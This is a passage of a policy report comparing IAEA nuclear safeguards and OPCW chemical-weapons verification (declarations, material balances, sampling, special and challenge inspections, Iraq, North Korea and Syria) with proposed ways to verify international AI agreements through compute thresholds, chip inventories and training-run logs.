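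The Secretariat then found that the convention had no explicit rules for declaring a newly listed chemical, which a laboratory might already have been working with lawfully and without a declaration. In the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), the Secretariat adapted the deadlines for ordinary yearly reports to such cases. If a laboratory planned to continue the work in 2021, its state had until 2 October 2020 to declare it. An AI agreement with an adjustable threshold would face the same question of how to handle declarations for models that developers had finished before the threshold was lowered.

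### Scientific advice and the biological treaty

The OPCW has a standing Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts, who advise the Director-General on what its schedules might be missing. The board can warn and recommend, but only a member state can propose a change to the schedules.

In 2025 a temporary working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board began studying AI, both as a risk to the convention and as a tool for the OPCW. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) gives one reason for concern. It describes an experiment in which Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug-discovery company took software that normally avoids toxic molecules and set it to search for them. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and many compounds that do not appear on public lists of weapons. The team made none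 of them, and a predicted poison may be impossible to make or may not work. But such software can produce candidates much faster than diplomats can list them, which makes the convention more reliant on the general purpose criterion.

The Biological Weapons Convention defines what it controls by purpose alone. Article I bans biological agents and toxins, whatever their origin, "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile use. The wording covers organisms that nobody could have built in 1972, and the parties have confirmed at their review conferences that it extends to artificially created and altered agents. Toxins such as ricin and saxitoxin fall under both this treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, because they are poisons that living things produce.

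The Biological Weapons Convention's purpose-based definition is hard to apply. A chemical inspector can compare the tonnes of a chemical in a tank with the tonnes ordered, but an inspector can learn little from a small quantity of a biological agent, because a laboratory can grow more. Without an agreed list or threshold, no laboratory has an international duty to declare itself, and each government decides whether its own work is justified.

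The parties discuss new science at their review conferences, as Wasil and colleagues describe, but biology can change a lot in the five years between conferences. Researchers published the CRISPR method of gene editing in June 2012, six months after the seventh review conference, and the eighth did not meet until November 2016. The parties discussed scientific developments at yearly meetings in between, but could not make decisions about them there.

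Several governments therefore want a standing scientific body. The main disagreement is over who would sit on it. A small panel chosen for expertise could work quickly, while a body open to every party would give poorer countries a voice and make it harder for anyone to dismiss the findings as foreign politics. Compromise proposals combine the two, with an open forum and a smaller group that writes the reports. The plan is part of the package that the treaty's working group still had in draft in August 2026. Even if the parties adopt the plan, the body would only advise. It could point out that a new technique makes a weapon easier to build, but the treaty has no list for the parties to update in response.

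### Training compute as a significant quantity

The closest AI counterpart to the significant quantity is a threshold for training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and places extra duties on its developer, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

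Both thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, are proxies for danger, as the IAEA's "significant quantity" is, but they have much less scientific support. A significant quantity corresponds to one bomb, and physicists can explain why 8 kg of plutonium is dangerous and 8 grams is not. No comparable theory connects either compute threshold to any particular harm.

The IAEA also has goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, and it sets detection probabilities when it plans its sampling, 90 per cent for "high" and 20 per cent for "low" in the 2001 glossary. An AI treaty would need equivalents. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare training runs above a threshold in advance. The parties would have to settle how large an undeclared run monitors must be able to detect, with what probability and how soon. They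 would also have to settle how to add up a run that a developer spreads across several sites, a problem similar to that of many small diversions of nuclear material.

The biggest difference is that the IAEA's significant quantity stays the same, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls each year as developers find better model designs, training methods and data. If that amount falls by a constant factor *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. The table applies this to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

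| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after one year | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1.3 years |

If the compute needed to train a model with a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that today takes just enough compute to come under California's law would drop below the European threshold in a little over two years. If the amount of plutonium needed for a weapon fell at the same rate, the IAEA's "significant quantity" would drop from 8 kg to about 300 grams in three years.

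The middle row is close to the best-known estimate, which comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues. The paper examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8 a year. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed that the rate had risen to a factor of about 4 a year. A factor of 6 a year is therefore a fast case, slightly above the top of the published interval.

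All of these rates could be misleading. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a skill such as planning a cyberattack may fall at a different rate. Their data also end before the spread of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the past gain appears only in very large training runs, and that progress for small models has been considerably slower. If they are right, a small developer would need longer to catch up than the bottom row suggests. But a developer can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which gives it some of the large model's ability for much less compute and could shorten that time.

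A training threshold also does not cover what happens after training. Daley notes that a model can gain new capabilities from more computing at inference time, when it is answering questions, without any new training. Generating one token takes roughly two operations for each weight, so a model with 100 billion weights uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to produce a million tokens of reasoning. If training it took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the reasoning adds only one part in 30 million. Giving the model a million tokens to think instead of a thousand would therefore not cross any plausible training threshold, even if the longer attempt solves a problem that the shorter one could not.

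Daley still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large training run needs chips, power and coordination and leaves evidence before anyone can deploy the model. He regards compute as a warning indicator and expects that monitors will have to change what they measure. His argument supports using a compute threshold but not fixing one permanently in a treaty.

### Whether a purpose would work better than a number

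The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a general rule in its main text and lists specific chemicals in an annex. The rule covered Novichok agents from the start, so states had to change only the annex to list them. A treaty that put a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in its main text would need a new round of ratifications for every revision.

EU legislators partly adopted this approach. The AI Act's legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and using more than 10²⁵ FLOP in training only creates a presumption that it does. A developer whose model is above that threshold can argue that it lacks those capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has them. The Commission can also change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's technology department will recommend each year, starting by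 January 2027, whether to update the state's definition, but only the legislature can change it.

The procedure for updating the chemical schedules is too slow for an AI treaty to copy. States took almost 20 months to list the Novichoks. In that time, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall about sixfold if it fell threefold a year, or nineteenfold if it fell sixfold a year. An AI treaty might instead lower its compute threshold by a set factor each year unless the parties voted to keep it unchanged. This would bring more ordinary models under the rules each year, so the parties would also need a way to exempt those that had proved harmless. Wasil and colleagues conclude that governing bodies will need strong technical expertise of their own to keep up with AI, and the parties would need such expertise to decide when to keep the threshold unchanged and which models to exempt.

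The chemical treaty's purpose criterion is harder to apply to AI. By the 1990s governments broadly agreed that nobody should use poison as a weapon. They have no such agreement about military AI, which many of them are buying. They could still ban narrower aims, such as using a model to design a biological weapon, which the Biological Weapons Convention already makes illegal for states. But a ban on hostile purposes would not cover a company that builds a dangerous system by mistake, because the company's purpose would be peaceful.

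For frontier AI, the general rule would therefore have to cover what a model can do and how well its developer controls it, as well as what anyone intends to do with it. Such a rule is harder to apply than the rule for chemicals, because tests can miss abilities that a determined user later draws out of the model. Governments would argue over borderline cases. A compute threshold would still be useful for deciding which models to test.

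The chemical treaty's class of unscheduled organic chemicals suggests a way to cover some of what that threshold misses. Inspectors under the treaty visit plants because of what the equipment could make, even when the product is harmless. A similar rule could require owners of large data centres to declare them whether the chips were training a model or running one, which would cover large-scale inference. A single user running a capable model on a few chips would still fall far below the size threshold for declaration, as would a small laboratory making a nerve agent.

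Someone would also need the power to change the list. If each state had to accept every change, as under the IAEA's agreements, the leading AI countries could reject updates and remain under an outdated threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure can bind a minority of states that object, but the United States and China would be unlikely to let other governments tighten limits on their most valuable models. If both insisted on a veto, either could keep a threshold in place long after better algorithms had made it meaningless.

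## Inspecting what states declare

Once a treaty has defined what it controls, each state reports what it has and inspectors check the report. IAEA inspectors can track plutonium and uranium by weight, but OPCW inspectors can't track every kilogram of chemicals because the industry makes too many products in too large a volume.

### A year of nuclear safeguards

Before a plant handles any nuclear material, the state sends the IAEA a questionnaire on the plant's layout, its capacity and how the material will move through it. Inspectors compare the building with the drawings, since an extra pipe could be used to remove material unseen. They also divide the plant into "material balance areas", each with fixed points where the operator measures the material going in or out. The state must keep this design information current. After the American and Israeli attacks on Iranian sites in June 2025,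 the IAEA (2026) asked Iran for new questionnaires on the damaged plants and a special report on its enriched uranium.

The operator keeps a running ledger of nuclear material, and the state reports each month's changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the month's end. About once a year, the operator pauses work, empties the equipment as far as possible, and counts and measures all the material. The state then submits a physical inventory listing, which *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes as a complete, itemised list of the material by type, quantity, form and location.

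Inspectors check that list by counting items and measuring some of them. A detector held against a container can identify the material inside from its gamma rays, and the rate at which the material emits neutrons indicates how much plutonium it contains. Inspectors also send a few samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, for chemical analysis, which is slower but much more accurate.

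IAEA inspectors choose the items to measure at random, and how many they measure depends on how many items a state would have to empty to collect a significant quantity. The IAEA's approximate formula is *n* = *N*(1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), where *n* is the number of items to measure, *N* the number in the store, *D* the number a diverter would have to empty and *β* the accepted chance of missing them all. Suppose a store holds 500 containers with half a kilogram of plutonium in each. Taking a significant quantity, 8 kg, means emptying 16 containers. Inspectors need about 67 measurements for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of those containers, but only seven for a 20 per cent chance.

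Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at the next visit. If a seal on a container is intact, the earlier measurement still holds. This is why the first goal of any return to Iran would be to check whether the agency's seals were unbroken and whether any material was missing, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026). After a long absence, seals are useful only if inspectors can still find the containers.

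Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can analyse single dust particles. At an enrichment plant, a few specks can reveal that the operator has enriched uranium beyond the declared level, even if the accounts balance. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) gives the agency's totals for 2025: nearly 3,000 field verifications, nearly 1,000 samples of all kinds, nearly 1,400 cameras in operation and more than 24,000 seals checked.

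Analysts in Vienna then compare what each state reported with what the inspectors found and with other sources, such as trade data and news reports. Krawec considers this cross-checking the reason the system works. To go undetected, a false figure in a ledger has to agree with a measurement, a seal record and perhaps another country's export report.

### What the accounts can detect

The central sum in nuclear accounting is the material balance, which the IAEA calculates for each balance area over each accounting period:

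material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 780 kg and then finds 317 kg on its premises, 3 kg is unaccounted for. This doesn't prove theft, because every instrument has some error and plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes. Inspectors ask whether the gap is larger than such causes could explain.

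In a big plant, the yearly material balance is often too uncertain to be of much use. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate roughly 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel. At a plant that size, a measurement error of 1 per cent would make the balance uncertain by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the 80 kg is a standard error, inspectors could have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, only for losses above about 260 kg.

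Such gaps occur in practice. In January 2003 Japan reported that its much smaller reprocessing plant at Tokai had yielded 206 kg less plutonium than expected over some 25 years. Japan later reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg by allowing for radioactive decay and plutonium in waste. Nobody produced evidence of diversion, but 59 kg is still more than seven significant quantities.

Calculating the balance more often helps because each balance covers less material. A monthly balance at the large plant would cover about 670 kg, so the same 1 per cent error would come to less than 7 kg. But a state could take a little each month, and a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every time, so its error adds up over the year. The IAEA therefore relies heavily at such plants on cameras, seals and its own instruments along the process line, which can detect unusual movements of material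 that the balance would miss.

Each year the agency draws a formal conclusion about each state from all this. For 2025 it reached conclusions on 179 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to the news site Elbalad's report on the agency's Safeguards Statement. For 32 of those 179, which have a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, it found that declared material remained in peaceful use. The statement covered Iran separately.

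The 11 states without a conclusion all still have the original 1974 version of the small quantities protocol, which simplifies safeguards for countries with little or no nuclear material. The Board of Governors decided in 2005 that this version was a weakness in the safeguards system, and the IAEA no longer draws conclusions for states where it still applies. There were 15 such states a year earlier.

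Inspectors may be unable to reach what a state has declared even when the state cooperates. According to the EU, wartime conditions outside Ukraine's control kept the IAEA from verifying some of Ukraine's declared material, and so from reaching the broader conclusion, although the IAEA found no sign of a weapons programme.

### Watching stockpiles burn

The OPCW's first task, verifying the destruction of declared chemical weapons, had a clear end. Eight states declared arsenals, and for each one inspectors checked the munitions and containers against the declaration, sealed the stores, and stayed at the destruction plant around the clock while it was running. They counted each munition as it went in, watched through cameras, and took samples to confirm that the agent was gone. The United States destroyed the last item of the declared stockpiles, a sarin-filled rocket, at the Blue Grass depot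 in Kentucky in July 2023, 11 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline. That brought the total destroyed to about 72,000 tonnes.

This is the strongest verification record of the three regimes, but it depended on unusual conditions. Inspectors never had to judge the purpose of a shell full of nerve agent, and its owner wanted to be seen destroying it. The count was also final because no plant was going to refill the shells.

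Some of the work continues. Inspectors returned to Blue Grass in October 2025 to verify the disposal of leftover components, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Japan also has to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items, and the Director-General told the Council that nobody should call the era of destruction finished until the rest were gone. The total also covers only what states declared, and in Syria inspectors were still looking for weapons that the former government had not declared.

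### Choosing which chemical plants to visit

Routine industry inspections have no such end point. The OPCW checks whether a plant matches its declaration and whether anyone there is making something more dangerous than what was declared. It does not try to account for all the chemicals that the world's industry makes and uses.

The schedules determine how closely inspectors examine a site. Inspectors most often visit facilities that make Schedule 1 chemicals, the ones most useful as weapons. The Secretariat decides how often to inspect Schedule 2 sites based on the risk it sees in the chemicals and the plant. It gives at least 48 hours' notice, and the team can stay for up to four days. Schedule 3 sites and the large class of other chemical plants get at least five days' notice, and inspections normally last a single day. The Secretariat picks these sites by a random draw, weighted to reflect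 what it knows about the plants and to spread visits fairly among countries.

In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states. Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2, 10 at Schedule 3 and 130 at other chemical plants. More than 4,000 of these other plants have been open to inspection in recent years, so at this rate each would be inspected about once every 30 years on average. Random selection can still deter, because a company can't know whether it will be next, but the chance of inspection in any one year is small. The Director-General warned in March 2026 that even the 210 inspections planned for that year might not be feasible, because travel costs were rising and several states had restricted operations.

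The inspection team tours the plant, compares the equipment with the declared process, and reviews production and shipping records. At a Schedule 2 site it may also take samples, mainly to look for Schedule 1 chemicals that should not be there. A portable instrument separates each sample into its components and identifies them by weight. WFUNA explains that if the result is disputed, samples can go to OPCW-designated outside laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests to keep that status.

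A finding is harder to dismiss when more than one laboratory reaches it. According to the OPCW (2025), Ukraine sent it grenade and soil samples from the front line on three occasions, and each time two laboratories, working separately, found the riot control agent CS. According to the same statement, states must declare the riot control agents they hold for police use but do not have to accept regular inspections of them. The Secretariat therefore cannot check in advance that the stocks stay with the police.

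### Which nuclear tools fit AI

Krawec examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looked for an AI equivalent of each, for both model development and computing hardware. She did not address whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". For each tool, she assessed how technically difficult it would be, whether one party could set it up alone, who would be willing and able to do it, and whether it would take a year or decades. She worked through three cases in detail.

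| IAEA tool | Equivalent for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of public information | A shared database of model releases, research papers, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, for information beyond a state's legal duties | Developers publish more about computing use, incidents, safety tests and outside audits | Medium |
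| Physical inventory listing | Confidential reports of all hardware in a data centre, from chips to cooling systems | Low |

The IAEA's database uses keywords to collect news, government publications, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and estimates its relevance, and analysts then confirm or discard it. Each analyst covers a group of countries and may spend five minutes to an hour a day on this. Researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission, which is why it has a high rating.

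Voluntary reporting gets a middle rating because developers already publish "system cards", documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. It depends on their willingness to continue, and Krawec suggests that the threat of legislation might encourage them to do so. Hardware reports come last because they need a central body with the power to demand them, and no such body exists.

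The ratings are Krawec's own judgements of how easy each tool would be to introduce, not how much it would detect. The three cases are ordered by how much consent each needs. A public database needs none, but it contains only what someone has published or leaked. The inventory listing is the hardest to obtain, and the IAEA's accounting depends on it. If governments built only the easy tools, they would have material to check declarations against, but no declarations.

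### Chip inventories and training records

A chip inventory could be more exact than a plutonium account, because chips come in whole units with serial numbers and can be counted without the measurement error of a reprocessing plant. The number of chips at the start of the year, plus deliveries, minus sales and scrapped units, should match the closing count exactly. Inspectors could compare the inventory with the manufacturers' sales records and seal unused racks.

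The weakness of counting chips is that their owner can misuse them without moving them. Nuclear accounting detects diversion because plutonium taken for a bomb is missing from the store, but a developer that runs a forbidden training job has the same number of chips afterwards. Inspectors would need evidence of what the chips had been used for, much as nuclear inspectors use dust samples to find out what an enrichment plant has been making.

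Most later proposals for getting that evidence build on *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023, named after a language model) by Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard. In his scheme, software built into each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short string of digits that would change if the weights changed but couldn't be used to reconstruct them. The developer would also keep a record of each training run, including its data, code, settings and intermediate copies of the weights.

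Inspectors would later read the logs of randomly chosen chips and ask the developer to match each fingerprint in them to a declared training run. They would then repeat part of that run on computers they trusted, to confirm that the recorded data and code lead from one copy of the weights to the next. They would also track chips from the factory onwards so that a developer could not train on unlogged ones.

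Repeating the whole training run would take as much computation as the original. Even repeating 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁴, which is still a substantial job. Two runs of the same code on different machines may also differ slightly because of rounding, so inspectors would have to accept near matches, and a developer could try to hide cheating within that tolerance. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which Shavit wrote with Dami Choi and David Duvenaud, addresses part of the problem. Its methods use the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just seen, which lets a verifier test whether the developer trained on the data in the record. In the paper's experiments, they caught a wide range of forged records.

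By 2025 researchers had moved towards combining several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out six largely independent layers for overseeing work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. The layers are deliberately redundant, like the IAEA's three streams, so that a cheat who defeats one still has to defeat the others. Baker and colleagues caution that much of the technology does not yet exist or has had no serious testing.

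Arms control practice gives some support to the emphasis on devices. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that inspectors from international bodies used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to check each other. The paper proposes continuous monitoring of computing as the main method of inspecting AI, with visits as a backup. It also identifies a staffing problem, because IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while the engineers best able to read a training record may earn $500,000 to $3 million in industry.

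### How many chips to check

A modest number of random checks can cover a very large number of chips. If a share *f* of the chips is misused, the chance that *n* random checks all miss the misused chips is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, this must fall to 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*). Inspectors would need about 298 checks if 1 per cent of the chips were misused, and about 3,000 if 0.1 per cent were. The total number of chips in the data centre hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

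Inspectors would estimate what share of the chips the training run they fear would use, just as the IAEA works out how many containers a diverter would have to empty. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and a training run uses 40 per cent of that on average. Reaching 10²⁶ operations within 90 days then takes about 32,000 chips. That is 3.2 per cent of a declared stock of one million, and about 92 checks are enough to find such a run. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs a tenth as many chips and takes about 930 checks to find with the same confidence. As better algorithms make smaller runs dangerous, the number of checks needed rises in inverse proportion to the size of the run.

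The figure of 298 checks holds only if each check covers the whole period in question. If inspectors can see only what a chip is doing when they check it, and the forbidden run lasts one month of the year, they would need about 3,600 checks. Shavit's logs would avoid this by preserving evidence of past work. Inspectors would also have to choose which chips to check, without giving the operator time to clear them.

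Inspectors must also recognise misuse when they encounter it, which is harder. If they recognise only half of the cases of misuse they examine, they need about 600 checks instead of 298. If a forbidden run leaves the same traces as a permitted one, no number of checks will find it. Wrongly flagging compliant chips also matters. A test that does so 1 per cent of the time would produce about three false alarms in every 298 checks, and each might start a dispute between governments.

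The calculation also assumes that the inventory is complete, because inspectors can sample only the chips on the list. If a developer keeps 32,000 chips in an undeclared building, inspectors can't find them by sampling the declared million, however many they check.

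## Finding what states do not declare

Even perfect accounts of declared nuclear material cannot show that a state has declared everything. If a state mines its own uranium and enriches it in buildings it has never reported, none of that uranium enters the accounts, so they still balance.

Comprehensive safeguards agreements have always covered all nuclear material in a state, declared or not. But until 1991 inspectors went only to agreed points inside declared plants. Many governments assumed that a cheating state would find it easier to divert material from a declared plant than to build a whole secret supply chain, and that foreign intelligence services would notice any attempt to build one.

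### Iraq in 1991

Iraq had been a party to the NPT since 1969. During the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly checked the fuel of the research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found it in place. In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered the country to give up any work on nuclear weapons and gave IAEA inspectors far wider access than a safeguards agreement provides.

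The inspectors discovered that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium for a bomb. The most advanced used huge electromagnets to separate the isotopes, a method that the United States had used in the Second World War and then dropped as inefficient. Iraqi scientists had done part of this work at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. Dust from the site contained uranium that Iraq's declared activities could not explain, and an Iraqi defector described the magnets. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying some of the magnets away from a military site near Fallujah while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots.

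The IAEA's earlier findings about the reactor fuel had been accurate, but they did not cover the rest of the country. In 1993 the agency began a programme to close this gap. It could make some changes under existing agreements, such as taking dust samples at places inspectors already visited and comparing declarations with satellite images, trade data and intelligence from member states. Access to more places required new consent from each state, so the Additional Protocol was made a separate agreement.

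### Special inspections and North Korea

The IAEA already had one power to look beyond declared plants. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it can request a special inspection, if necessary at an undeclared site, when the state's information and routine inspections are not enough for it to do its job. The Board of Governors reaffirmed this right in February 1992, and the agency tried to use it in North Korea a year later.

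North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. Samples that inspectors took at the Yongbyon nuclear centre suggested several rounds of separation over a longer period. The United States also gave the agency satellite photographs of two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. In February 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General, requested a special inspection of both sites.

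North Korea refused access, saying that the two sites were military and had no connection to its nuclear programme. On 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported the case to the Security Council in April, and North Korea suspended its decision to leave in June, but the inspectors never got into the sites.

The agency had detected the contradiction within months of its first visits, but it had difficulty getting access. The Board can declare access "essential and urgent", which makes refusal a breach of the agreement, but neither the Board nor the inspectors can force a state to let them in. In the three decades that followed, the IAEA did not demand a special inspection from any other unwilling state.

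### What the Additional Protocol adds

A state that accepts the Additional Protocol must report its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle (even if it uses no nuclear material), every building on its nuclear sites, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must also report which factories make key equipment and any exports of that equipment. If a factory makes parts for enrichment centrifuges in a country with no declared enrichment plant, analysts can ask why before they have found any uranium.

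The protocol also creates "complementary access", the right to visit places that routine inspections do not cover. The agency normally gives 24 hours' notice. Inspectors who are already on a nuclear site need to give only two hours' notice to see another building there, or less in exceptional cases. They can also ask to take samples outside the declared sites. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring place or by other means.

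The agency cannot use complementary access to search anywhere at will. Away from nuclear sites, it generally needs a reason, such as a contradiction in the state's reports, and it may not use complementary access to check every declaration systematically. But it can request access without formally accusing the state of anything, which makes complementary access much easier to use than a special inspection.

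To decide where to look, the agency's staff list the routes by which a particular state could obtain enough material for a weapon, including routes that combine declared plants with secret ones, and estimate how long each would take. According to the IAEA, experts from 13 member states and the European Commission helped it define a model of an undeclared facility, with standard times for processing a significant quantity. Routes of two years or less count as near term, those of two to five years as medium term, and anything longer as long term. The agency gives the most attention to short routes and to those that use the most sensitive material.

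By mid-2025 the agency had applied this refined method to 45 states. In almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. The agency presents this as a sign of efficiency, but it was also under pressure to stay within its existing resources, so the figures do not show how many visits it would have made with more money.

### The broader conclusion

According to a summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, the IAEA bases its "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use on finding no sign that anyone diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities. Because the second finding is a judgement that something is absent, its value depends on how thoroughly the IAEA searched and how well it could observe.

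In 2024 the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements in force. A year later 138 states had both, according to Elbalad, but the number with the conclusion was still 75. Ratifying the protocol is therefore only a first step towards the conclusion, and more than two-fifths of the states that have ratified it still lack the conclusion.

The agency has to renew the conclusion every year. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates received it for the fourth year. In most of the 75 states (71 in 2024, by JAEA's count), the agency applies "integrated safeguards", a combination of measures that usually lets it make fewer routine inspections of declared material. This gives states a practical reward for openness. But if the conclusion were wrong, the agency would have missed undeclared activity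 and would also be inspecting the declared plants less often.

### The Syrian reactor

Syria had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. The IAEA had not found the building, and the United States did not share its intelligence about the site with the agency until April 2008. Inspectors made one visit that June, after Syria had cleared the ruins, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria then refused to let them return. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

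The case made no further progress until the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In August 2026, Syria's new government gave inspectors access to a site in Deir ez-Zor province for the first time since 2008, according to Fayez and Dincel (2026), in *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site for 1st time*. Soon afterward, the agency found that Syria had been building a nuclear reactor, according to ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). Mediafax's *Siria construia în secret un reactor nuclear sub regimul lui Bashar al-Assad*, a Romanian summary of the Associated Press story, adds that the agency confirmed a fuel production plant and a fuel storage site.

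Grossi said on 7 September that the reactor had been almost complete and lacked only fuel, the Greek news site Newsbeast (2026) reported. Inspectors had found 73 tonnes of uranium, 55 of them in fuel rods. He would not say that the programme was clearly military, but said this type of reactor was very efficient at making material for weapons.

Nineteen years passed between the air strike and this confirmation. An Additional Protocol might have helped once someone had identified the site, because the agency could have requested access at a day's notice. But Syria was free to refuse the protocol, and a government hiding a reactor would be unlikely to mention it in the longer declaration it requires. The agency can now observe more for itself, and it acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025, according to Xinhua. Its analysts still need a reason to study a particular building in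 the desert.

That reason has often come from outside. An Iranian opposition group exposed part of Iran's nuclear programme in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons programme, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Even with a lead, inspectors may not get an answer. In May 2025 the IAEA was still reporting that Iran had not credibly explained undeclared material and activities at three places.

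### The OPCW's challenge inspections

Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. On paper, this is a stronger right of entry than either IAEA agreement provides. Under the convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article, the requesting state must say which part of the treaty it thinks the other state has broken and supply the information behind its concern.

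The request goes to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time, and preparations begin as soon as the paperwork is in order. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all Council members vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. That takes 31 of the 41 members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part, so a state with only a few allies on the Council cannot block an inspection.

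Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before a challenge inspection team reaches the point of entry, usually an airport. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of the convention's verification annex, then allows much more time before anyone has to open a building to the inspectors. People often say that inspectors can enter any site within 12 hours, but the treaty does not provide for that.

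| Time from the team's arrival in the country | What must happen |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before | The Director-General tells the state which site the team will inspect |
| By 12 hours after | The state starts recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| By 24 hours after | The state accepts the requested boundary of the site or proposes another |
| By 36 hours after | The team reaches the boundary (24 hours for most declared facilities) |
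| By 108 hours after | The state gives access inside the requested boundary |

With the shortest notice, a state could therefore take five days to let the team in. Much of that time is for negotiating the site's boundary. If the two sides have not agreed within 72 hours of the team's arrival at the site, the state's proposed boundary becomes final, but the state must still give access within the area originally requested. Meanwhile, inspectors at the boundary can photograph traffic, take air and soil samples and check vehicles leaving the site, though not people or their private cars. Once inside, they negotiate how much they may see. The treaty is stricter for declared chemical facilities, where it generally limits the discussion before entry to three hours.

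In five days a state could move papers and small equipment, but it probably could not remove a production plant or every trace of what the plant made. The procedure is therefore better suited to detecting industrial production than a small laboratory.

From 1997 until at least 2024, no state requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States repeatedly accused other members of violations. The threat of inspection alone could be deterring cheating, but that explanation fits poorly with the accusations.

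The risks to the accuser better explain why no state has requested an inspection. Handing over the evidence may expose an intelligence source. If inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence, and the Council may consider whether the accuser abused its right and should pay part of the cost. The accused could also demand an inspection in return. Governments have gentler options, such as asking for clarification, which the other state must supply within ten days. After so many years without a request, the first one would look like a serious escalation.

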